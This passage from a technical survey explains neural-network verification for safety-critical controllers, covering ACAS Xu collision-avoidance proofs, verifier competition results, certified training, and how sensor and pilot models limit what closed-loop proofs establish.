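Julian and Kochenderfer obtained a proof that covers every starting position, but for a simpler system. They built HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of an early ACAS Xu, because the real system was still under development and parts of it weren't public. It has 40 networks with layers half as wide, and both aircraft fly at a fixed speed, 200 feet per second for one and 185 for the other. The analysis divided the inputs into 74 million pieces and, by Bak and Tran's account, took 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's search with the larger ACAS Xu networks took 60.6 seconds and found no near-collisions.

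That comparison makes the newer method look somewhat better than it is. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers the networks without rounding. It also allows for an intruder that turns at up to 1 degree per second and an own aircraft that turns faster or slower than advised. With looser limits on the aircraft's motion, their method could no longer rule out collisions. But their method over-approximates, so those collisions may not be real, whereas the backward search can replay what it finds.

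### A different measure of safety

The designers judged the system by how often near-collisions occur in a large set of simulated encounters, with noisy sensors and many different flight paths. They never promised that there would be no collisions. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found a near-collision probability of 1.472 in 10,000 with the lookup table. Their first set of 45 networks was about 25% worse, at 1.846. They then removed a sudden jump in the scores from the training data, added it back after the network had run, and adjusted the training in other ways. The final networks reached 1.451, practically the same as the table.

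This measure makes sense because no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that tries to hit the aircraft, so an absolute standard would fail every design. But an overall rate can hide the collisions that a system causes. A system that prevents 1,000 near-collisions and causes 10 new ones scores very well, and nobody sees the 10 unless they look for them. Bak and Tran's intruder isn't trying to hit anything, and in the encounter with the fast intruder from behind, the aircraft would have been safe if it had done nothing.

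Their results are weak evidence about aircraft in service, because the networks are early prototypes and the search doesn't show how often such encounters occur in real airspace. The search also doesn't show that compression caused the wrong turns. Bak and Tran did not run the original lookup table through the same search, so the table could have had the same wrong turns.

### Repairs since 2022

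Recent work on these systems has mostly tried to remove the difference between the networks and the table. Christensen's group at the German Aerospace Center does this with a *Safety Net*. After training, they run the network on every grid point of the table and store the table's answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the software checks this store first and uses the network only if the store has no answer. They built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the grid points right, and the whole system was far smaller than the table.

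The result matches the table exactly at the grid points. Between grid points, the guarantee holds only if the software first rounds to the nearest one. An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu itself used network verifiers to check 304,000 boxes covering whole regions between grid points, but only for aircraft at the same height, each flying at one fixed speed.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables without using neural networks. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state, and it saves space by storing identical parts only once. The current ACAS Xu design has five tables of 944 megabytes each for horizontal advice. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table and give the same advisory in every state. If that holds up in practice, much of the original reason for using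 networks disappears. However, the diagrams don't store the scores, which the system needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the old networks with these tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where no turn is needed, but in only 57 to 70% of the states where one is. Some of this gap may come from changes to the tables, since the networks were trained on an earlier table.

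They then checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves, and four failed for at least one table. These failures are weaker evidence against the properties than they seem. Two of the properties failed only for previous advisories that the original statements didn't cover. The other two were originally about scores, which the diagrams leave out, so the group must have tested reworded versions. Still, when a table and a sensible-sounding property disagree, somebody has to decide which is wrong.

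Both repairs treat the table as correct. Christensen's group call their system 100% correct, meaning that it agrees with the table at every grid point. Neither group proves that aircraft following the table stay apart. If the table contains a turn like the one that brought the slow aircraft back into the intruder's path, a Safety Net or a decision diagram will reproduce it exactly.

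## How large a problem each kind of tool can solve

In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours to answer one question about the aircraft networks and ran out of time on others. In July 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 standard questions about those networks at VNN-COMP, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for tools that verify networks in isolation. A smaller competition, ARCH-COMP, tests closed-loop tools. Their results are the best public evidence of how large a problem each kind of tool can solve.

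### Networks alone

A question at VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers score each tool on a set of questions as a percentage of the best tool's points, so a set of 12 questions counts as much as a set of 1,080. A set goes into the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it, and into an extended track otherwise.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended sets, and α,β-CROWN won both tracks. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track (only some of the tools appear here):

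| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Solved (of 3,373) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

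The winner solved 94% of the questions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds with fixed and with tuned slopes, and never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods matter mostly for proofs.

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, tuned linear bounds and branch and bound, and beat every established verifier except one. This suggests that writing a good verifier is becoming less of an obstacle, and that the remaining obstacles are algorithms and computing time.

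### What the 94% is made of

Almost a third of the 3,373 questions come from a single set about classifying sentences. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons classifies the sentence. For each sentence, the set defines the smallest box that contains the lists for its generated rewordings. A proof covers every point in the box, but it applies to the small classifier, not to the language model. A rewording that wasn't generated may also fall outside the box.

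Other sets are weighted toward hard questions. For the CIFAR-100 set, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, the proposers removed every question that the basic CROWN method could settle. The winner solved 80% of the rest. The overall 94% therefore averages over sets selected in very different ways, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of success on a new network.

### The largest networks

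The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (learned numbers) and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN must have solved some of the 18 questions about it, by proof or counterexample, because it scored more than 2,300, which is impossible for a tool with no points on one of the 24 sets of questions. But some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change.

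The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of verification problems contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. In another set, the task is to check whether a robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of that kind can be hard to get and still be of little use to the robot's designer.

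Language models are *transformers*, networks in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies computed quantities together, which makes it harder to bound than a relu. The competition's transformer set has two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers each, and the classifiers label only about 60% of photographs correctly in a ten-class task. The property to verify is that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range never changes the label.

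α,β-CROWN left 209 regular questions unsolved, and at least 91 of those belong to other sets, so it solved at least 82 of the 200 transformer questions. Nearly all of these must be proofs, because the team had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. Verifiers can therefore prove robustness for transformers of roughly 70,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is 100,000 times as large.

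That may not be the record, because another set contains image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of which are also transformers. α,β-CROWN proved eight properties of networks in this set, but the published totals don't show whether any of the eight concerned a transformer. These networks have only five inputs, so they are easier to verify than their size suggests. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on a method for large GPT models, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

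### Counting wrong answers

The number of wrong answers depends partly on how the judges treat rounding. Suppose one tool reports that a property holds, and another submits an input whose output misses the forbidden region by less than a millionth. If the judges accept that input as a counterexample, the first tool was wrong. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition both ways:

| Wrong answers in 2025 | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
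|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

In 2026 the organizers changed the rule so that a near miss earns points for the tool that finds it but doesn't count against a tool that reported "holds".

Some of the errors have causes other than rounding. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "holds" if none of them breaks the property, without computing an over-approximation. Its developer describes this method as unsound. In 2026 the newcomer Agate gave 955 wrong answers, many of them because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

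α,β-CROWN gave one bad answer among more than 3,000, which is a good record for a large program. That answer may have been a missing counterexample rather than a false proof. Still, nobody can use the score to check an individual "holds" answer. The organizers want tools to eventually supply a proof with each "holds" answer.

### Closed loops

In ARCH-COMP 2026, four tools attempted to verify 12 systems. Sasaki and colleagues don't rank the tools. They describe the networks as fairly simple, and none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

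The controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, for example, has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 9,300 parameters. VGG-16 is about 15,000 times as large. This comparison slightly understates how much the closed-loop tools compute, because they have to pass a set through the drone's network 50 times instead of once.

Here are the times for proofs on some of the systems:

| System | State variables | Control cycles | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
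|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no result listed | no proof |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no result listed |

During a five-second run, the quadrotor has to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere from -0.4 to 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided these starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach proved the claim only after its developers shrank each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. But JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach found a proof for the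 double pendulum and CORA didn't, so CORA isn't the strongest tool on every problem.

Nobody has proved the docking property for the full starting set. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer to its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

The closest allowed starting point is about 99 metres away, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. The fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396, less than 2% below the limit, so even a slightly loose enclosure will cross it there. With the range of each starting velocity halved, the fastest starting speed is 0.198 and JuliaReach completes the proof in seven seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit being a curved function of the state, the only one of its kind in the competition. The thin margin probably adds to the difficulty.

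With CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the difficulty is the number of control cycles. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 cycles, ten times as many as any other system in the competition. The specification is also strict, requiring the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on. CORA proved this with each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

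The organizers reused the 2025 systems and hardware, and the four tools' verdicts were essentially the same as the year before. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum, for instance, took 14 minutes instead of 40 after its developers rewrote part of the code. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) but not in 2026. Over the same year, VNN-COMP grew from seven tools to 13.

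One reason may be that a new network verifier can read every VNN-COMP question in a standard format. ARCH-COMP distributes its plants as program code and its specifications as plain text, so each team has to translate them. Sasaki and colleagues hope a shared format would bring in more tools, and also ask for larger networks and harder plants.

### When a network verifier has to handle the plant

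Part of the difference in size comes from the question being asked, because the few VNN-COMP sets with a plant built in also use small networks. One set contains *safety certificates* for control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate is a network that defines a region of states, and the verifier must show that every state in the region is safe and that the system never leaves it. A proof of this invariant covers all future time. The proposers merge the certificate, the controller and the plant into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 questions, proving six properties and refuting the other six.

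Another set concerns Lyapunov functions for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its networks have only 275 parameters, and a small ReLU network approximates the drone's equations of motion. This makes the question easy to write in the standard format, but a proof then covers only the approximation, and someone would still have to bound the difference between it and the drone. Neither set shows that a network verifier could handle a controller the size of VGG-16.

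### The same network on a different clock

In ARCH-COMP, immrax lets the network update its command continuously, while the other three tools hold each command until the next reading. This difference reverses the verdict for one system.

The system is a single pendulum that starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright. Its angle must lie between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second into the run. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does when each network command is held for 0.05 seconds. When the same network and pendulum run with continuous updates, a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the range after half a second.

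This can happen with the cart if it starts at x = 1 and moves at speed u = −0.5x. If the controller holds each command for one unit of time, the cart is at 0.5 after one unit and 0.25 after two. If the command updates continuously, it weakens as the cart approaches the mark, and the cart is only at 0.37 after two units. The cart therefore meets a requirement to be within 0.3 of the mark by then only when the controller holds each command.

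The reverse happens with controller A, u = −2.5x. The cart moves further from the mark at every step when the controller holds each command until the next update, but it approaches the mark without overshooting when the controller updates continuously. Neither assumption is always the worse case, so a proof under one doesn't carry over to the other. An engineer who changes a controller's update rate therefore has to redo the closed-loop proof.

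The results are less clear for a second system, a rotating body that must avoid a set of unsafe states for three seconds. Three tools proved it safe with held commands. For immrax, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in their results table but write in the text that the tool verified the property. The violation is more consistent with their statement elsewhere that continuous updates can change the outcome for this system, and with a disparity of this kind that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported in 2025. Neither immrax result is good evidence without a correction.

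### Training a network so that it can be verified

Two networks of the same size can differ enormously in how hard they are to verify, in large part because of how they were trained. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on individual examples. *Certified training* also computes bounds on the network's output over a small box around each example, often with interval arithmetic, and penalizes the network if the worst case within those bounds is a wrong answer. This pushes the weights towards values for which simple bounds are tight.

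The method doesn't remove the need for a strong verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN got up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 questions per network, and about 5% of the questions timed out. Two of the networks, which differ in width, show why that matters:

| Ten-class photographs, changes of up to 2/255 | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
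| Labelled correctly | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |

Nobody can tell whether the narrower or the wider network is more robust until a verifier settles the questions that timed out. The narrower one looks more robust now, but if every timeout were robust, its share would rise to 72.6% and the wider network's to 74.6%. For the 2026 competition, the organizers accepted 60 questions about these six networks, including 18 that had timed out before. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and PyRAT solved 16.

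Training a network to withstand larger changes also makes it less accurate. Two networks trained for changes of up to 8/255, four times as large, correctly label only about 57% of the same kind of photographs.

ARCH-COMP includes a direct test of training in a closed loop. A simulated robot must drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds (30 control cycles). Two controllers do this, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first comes from standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from one state at a time. The second comes from a version that passes a set of nearby states through the network and updates the weights from the result.

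| Time for a proof | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 33 s |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the second controller as on the first, and it could prove the property for the first only by repeatedly splitting the set. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second. The task, the plant and the network size are the same for both controllers, so the number of neurons can't explain the difference.

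A likely reason is that the second controller's commands vary less across nearby states. For the cart, the enclosure from the crude tool that adds ranges reached 57.7 after ten steps under u = −0.5x, but it reaches only 2.6 under the gentler u = −0.1x. The gentler controller is also slower. In ten steps it brings a cart from 1 to 0.35, while the other brings it to 0.001. Training for verifiability can involve the same kind of trade-off, so a designer has to check that the controller still does its job. The second controller does, since the proofs include reaching the goal.

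The double pendulum results seem to point the other way, but its two controllers face different requirements. The tools proved the property for the controller called "less robust" and found a violation for the one called "more robust". The less robust controller updates every 0.05 seconds and must keep all four state variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The more robust one updates every 0.02 seconds and must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Both start with every variable between 1.0 and 1.3, so the top of the starting range is 0.7 below the upper limit for the less robust controller and only 0.2 below it for the more robust one. To learn which controller is safer, someone would have to test both against the same requirement.

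## Whether the models of sensors and people are right

A closed-loop proof holds for the equations used to model the system. It stops applying as soon as a sensor gives a reading that those equations rule out or a driver does something they leave out. Researchers can test the sensor model directly by building the verified car, driving it and counting the crashes.

### A verified racing car in a real corridor

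Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, ran this test on a one-tenth-scale car. The car drives along a corridor at up to 2.4 metres per second and must make a right-angled turn. Its only sensor is a lidar, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. A network turns 21 of these distances into a steering command ten times a second.

A corridor with straight walls is simple enough for an equation. If a wall is a distance d away and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular, then

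reading = d / cos φ

When a lidar ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty about the car's heading causes a large uncertainty about the reading. For a wall 0.75 metres away, rays at 10 and 11 degrees from the perpendicular give readings of 0.762 and 0.764 metres, while rays at 80 and 81 degrees give 4.32 and 4.79 metres. Near the corner, the same ray might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each case separately. Only about a tenth of the verification time went on the network, and the rest went on the car and its lidar.

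The group tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. They used Verisig, the tool that turns a network into a hybrid system, and cut the strip into slices 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. Verisig proved the claim for seven of 12 controllers, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. It could almost handle 41 rays but not 61, and a full scan has 1,081.

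The group then drove all 12 controllers 20 times each in a real corridor with the same dimensions. The real corridor had reflective surfaces, and when a surface deflects a ray, the lidar detects open space where there is a wall. The group covered most of these surfaces for half of the runs.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
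| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the lidar equations were roughly right, and about 90% of runs were safe whether or not the controller had been verified. A few lidar faults remained, and verified controllers crashed six times. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from these runs that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe driving, but the counts support a weaker conclusion.

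In the unmodified corridor, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. Verisig had needed the thinner slices for only these two. The other five, which it verified with the wider slices, each drove safely in nine of ten runs. So the controllers that were harder to verify crashed more often, even though all seven had been verified. This makes sense, because a controller that reacts sharply to small changes in its input needs thin slices and also reacts sharply to a false reading. But the sample is small, and the five safer controllers were all trained with a different algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

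The group easily imitated the faults in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. The controller that had crashed ten times out of ten was then safe in only 24% of runs, while two of the more robust controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. But the group could not train a controller that withstood the faults.

### Adding the faults to the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to include the lidar's faults in the model. Their 115 recorded runs of the racing car did not include its position, so they estimated it from the lidar scans. They then trained a network that takes the car's position and the ideal scan and predicts which rays will be lost. The model sets those rays to the maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the original controller.

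The largest noise network got every ray right in nearly all the recorded scans, but for the proof the group used a smaller one that did so in 87% of scans. Three controllers that had driven safely in 80 to 90% of their runs in the unmodified corridor were safe in 88 to 98% of simulated runs with this noise and no denoiser. A fourth, which had crashed in every run in that corridor, was safe in 29% of simulated runs. The simulated noise therefore seems to cause slightly too few crashes, though ten runs per controller in the corridor are too few to be sure. Nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 99.7%.

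With the denoiser added, Verisig proved that one controller makes the turn safely from anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip. The proof had 8,236 pieces that took an average of three hours each, which would be almost three years of computing if a machine ran them one after another.

The new theorem is closer to the real corridor than the old one, but it still covers only the faults the noise network produces. In 13% of the recorded scans, that network got at least one ray wrong, and the resulting steering command was sometimes off by the full range of 30 degrees. All 115 runs went into training, leaving none for a separate test. Waite and colleagues leave an experiment on a real car to future work. Moving the car to a corridor with different metal fittings would also require recording new runs.

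Some noise is much easier to model than lost lidar rays. The group also verified a version of Mountain Car, the exercise with the weak car and two hills, in which the controller estimates the car's position from a small image. The proof covers a range of blur and contrast. A network can learn these effects well because they change an image gradually, whereas a lidar reading jumps when the ray is lost.

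### Images that no equation describes

Apart from reflections, the positions of a car and the walls determine what its lidar reads. An aircraft's position on a runway doesn't determine what its camera records. The picture also depends on the light, the weather, the skid marks and which part of the dashed centreline is in view. To state a precondition for the network, an engineer would have to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway", as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, put it. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

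Researchers therefore replace the camera with a mathematical model. Their usual example is a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from the image, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering angle.

Katz and colleagues trained a *generative adversarial network* to stand in for the camera. In this method, a generator produces images while a second network learns to tell them from the training images, and each improves by competing with the other. Here the generator G takes p, θ and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, which represent everything else that can affect the picture. Joined to the controller C, it gives

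steering angle = C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

This network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing closed-loop methods can handle it. The group let z₁ and z₂ take any allowed value at every step, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every image that the generator can produce.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues later examined how far such proofs reach by dividing the states into 16,384 cells. With one update per second, they could guarantee that an aircraft starting in 90% of the cells stays on the runway. The share fell to 76% at ten updates per second and to zero at a hundred. Their own method for continuous updates reached 84%, but network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the error bounds of its linear models for about 80% of the cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the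 accumulated error by analysing two control steps at once. In one test with coarse cells, this proved safety at three seconds, which the one-step version failed to do.

These methods tighten the bounds but don't make the generated images more realistic. The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. It was too complicated for most verifiers, so Katz's group trained a smaller network to imitate it, and the proof covers the images that this smaller network produces.

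The group measured part of this gap. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the small generator can produce. If the distances are small, the generator covers the training images well. But the distances don't measure how well it covers conditions missing from the training images, such as snow.

### From an error table to a probability

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling images altogether. They replace both the camera and the network with a table of the network's errors. Their network is TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and belongs to an experimental Boeing taxiing system. They had 11,108 images with known positions, which they sorted into five bands for distance from the centreline and three for heading. The counts for heading were:

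| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet has a 67.5% chance of reading its heading correctly and a 30.4% chance of reading it as left. Adding simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion makes the whole loop a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the chance that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

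The first two moves are easy to work out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet reads its position as central with probability 0.842 and as left of centre with probability 0.01. The controller wrongly turns right if the readings are "central, heading left", or "left of centre" with a heading of left or straight:

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.01 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

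The aircraft is now right of centre and points right. Another right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of that turn, calculated the same way, is 0.037, so the chance of an error within two moves is about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. Errors to the left add almost nothing. PRISM can do this calculation for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

The group also tested a runtime check based on rules extracted from TaxiNet, which link certain patterns of neuron values to large errors. If an image triggers one of these rules, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts and goes to a safe state. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass. On those, the share of correct headings rises from 70% to 76%, and of correct positions from 62% to 66%. With the new tables, the chance of an error within two moves falls from 1% to about 0.4%, as long as the system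 doesn't abort first. Analysis with PRISM also gave lower error probabilities with the check, and a very small probability of aborting.

That last result assumes that each new picture passes or fails the check independently of the others. If 17.9% of pictures fail, the probability of three independent failures in a row is only 0.6%. But a low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next two as well. The same problem affects the misreadings, because in the Markov chain an aircraft that has just misread its heading is as likely to read it correctly next time as any other aircraft in the same state.

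The probabilities are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the system's error probability, but it could not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. They also left out every misreading that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet read none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence.

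### Bright and dark

The error table changes with the light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet read the heading as left 621 times and as straight 499 times.

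They made a separate Markov chain for each condition and joined them in blocks of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. The worst-case chances of an error over two blocks are:

| Light in the two blocks | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
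| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure describes an imaginary aircraft for which the light changes at random at every step. For a real aircraft, it is about ten times too high in good light and little more than half the true figure in the dark. An engineer who made a single error table from a mixed set of images would get this kind of result, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem.

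Nobody knows in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for blocks in any order. It requires a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be, with two features. From any start that meets the condition, each kind of block must lead to an error with probability at most ε, and if there is no error, the condition must hold again at the end. Then the chance of an error in k blocks is at most

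1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 1%, the chance of an error over ten blocks is at most 9.6%, whatever the order of bright and dark. The condition plays the same role as an invariant in an ordinary closed-loop proof. But the rule covers only conditions that have a table, so a taxiway in fog would need its own images.

### A bound from recorded runs

Engineers can also bound the sensor's error statistically and use the bound in a closed-loop proof. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers record 99 runs, note the largest sensor error in each, sort these numbers and take the 95th smallest as the bound. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the bound. For n runs and an allowed failure rate δ,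 the bound is the k-th smallest number, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The cart under controller B stays in its band if every sensor reading is off by at most 1. If the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, each the largest in its run, is 0.8, a new run has at least a 95% chance of staying in the band. Using the largest error in each run matters because a bound that holds for 95% of single images guarantees very little about a run with 50 of them.

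A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 runs. The runs also have to come from the controller that engineers intend to use, because a different controller would steer the machine to different places, where its camera would take different pictures. Waite's group mention a related statistical bound for their own models but leave adding it to the proof for future work.

The various substitutes for a sensor therefore support quite different claims:

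| Substitute | What the result establishes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar equations | No crash from any allowed start | Scans without reflections |
| Learned lidar noise | No crash from any allowed start | Faults that the noise network produces, based on one corridor |
| Image generator | The aircraft stays on the runway | Every image the generator can produce |
| Error table | A probability of leaving the taxiway | Independent images from the same distribution as the test set |
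| Conformal bound | A minimum probability that a run is safe | Runs from the same source as the recorded ones |

### A pilot who can choose

People are harder to model than cameras, because even a person who follows instructions has some freedom in how they follow them. VerticalCAS, one of the systems in the yearly competition for closed-loop tools, includes a little of this freedom. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend". For most advisories, a pilot who isn't yet complying can choose among three accelerations. For "do not descend", these are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

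The specification is meant to hold for every choice. But some tools can't efficiently handle them all, so the competition allows two fixed strategies. The "middle" pilot always takes the middle value, and the "worst" pilot always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. In the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report, the tools that tried a strategy agreed on every verdict:

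| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | violation |
| −25.5 | violation | violation |
| −28.5 | violation | violation |

The equations show why −22.5 is the borderline case. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Suppose the gap starts at 129 feet and the network immediately advises the pilot not to descend. With the middle acceleration, 9.4 feet per second squared, the gap after one, two and three seconds is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet. With the gentlest, 8.05, it is 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, so a difference in acceleration that a pilot might barely notice changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

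A late reaction matters far more. If the pilot starts to pull up one second late, the gap after two seconds is about 89 feet even with the strongest of the three accelerations. The tools proved the case starting at −19.5 feet per second safe for both strategies, but with the same delay it is no longer safe, because the gap falls to about 95 feet. Neither strategy allows for any delay, so the proofs apply only to a pilot who reacts at once.

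To include delay, a modeller can add to the state the advisory the pilot is currently following. At each second, the pilot may continue with the old advisory or switch to the new one, up to some maximum delay. The tool then has to cover every combination of delay and acceleration. Even without delay, three choices of acceleration at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences. It takes less computation to give the tool a range of accelerations as a bounded disturbance, which covers all the choices at once but makes the enclosure larger. The proof for HorizontalCAS, the imitation of ACAS Xu, used a range of turn rates in this way.

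Even without delay, a proof for the "worst" pilot doesn't necessarily cover all pilots. That pilot makes the worst choice for the next second, but the choice also affects which advisory comes next. A pilot who seems more careful now could receive a weaker advisory and end up closer to the intruder a few seconds later.

A violation in this benchmark is also less serious than it sounds. The specification checks only the vertical gap, and the ten seconds begin 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The aircraft are still well apart horizontally when the ten seconds end, so a real pilot would have more time to correct a late start.

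### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with an operator behind the wheel. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to separate the failures of perception, software design and human supervision. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

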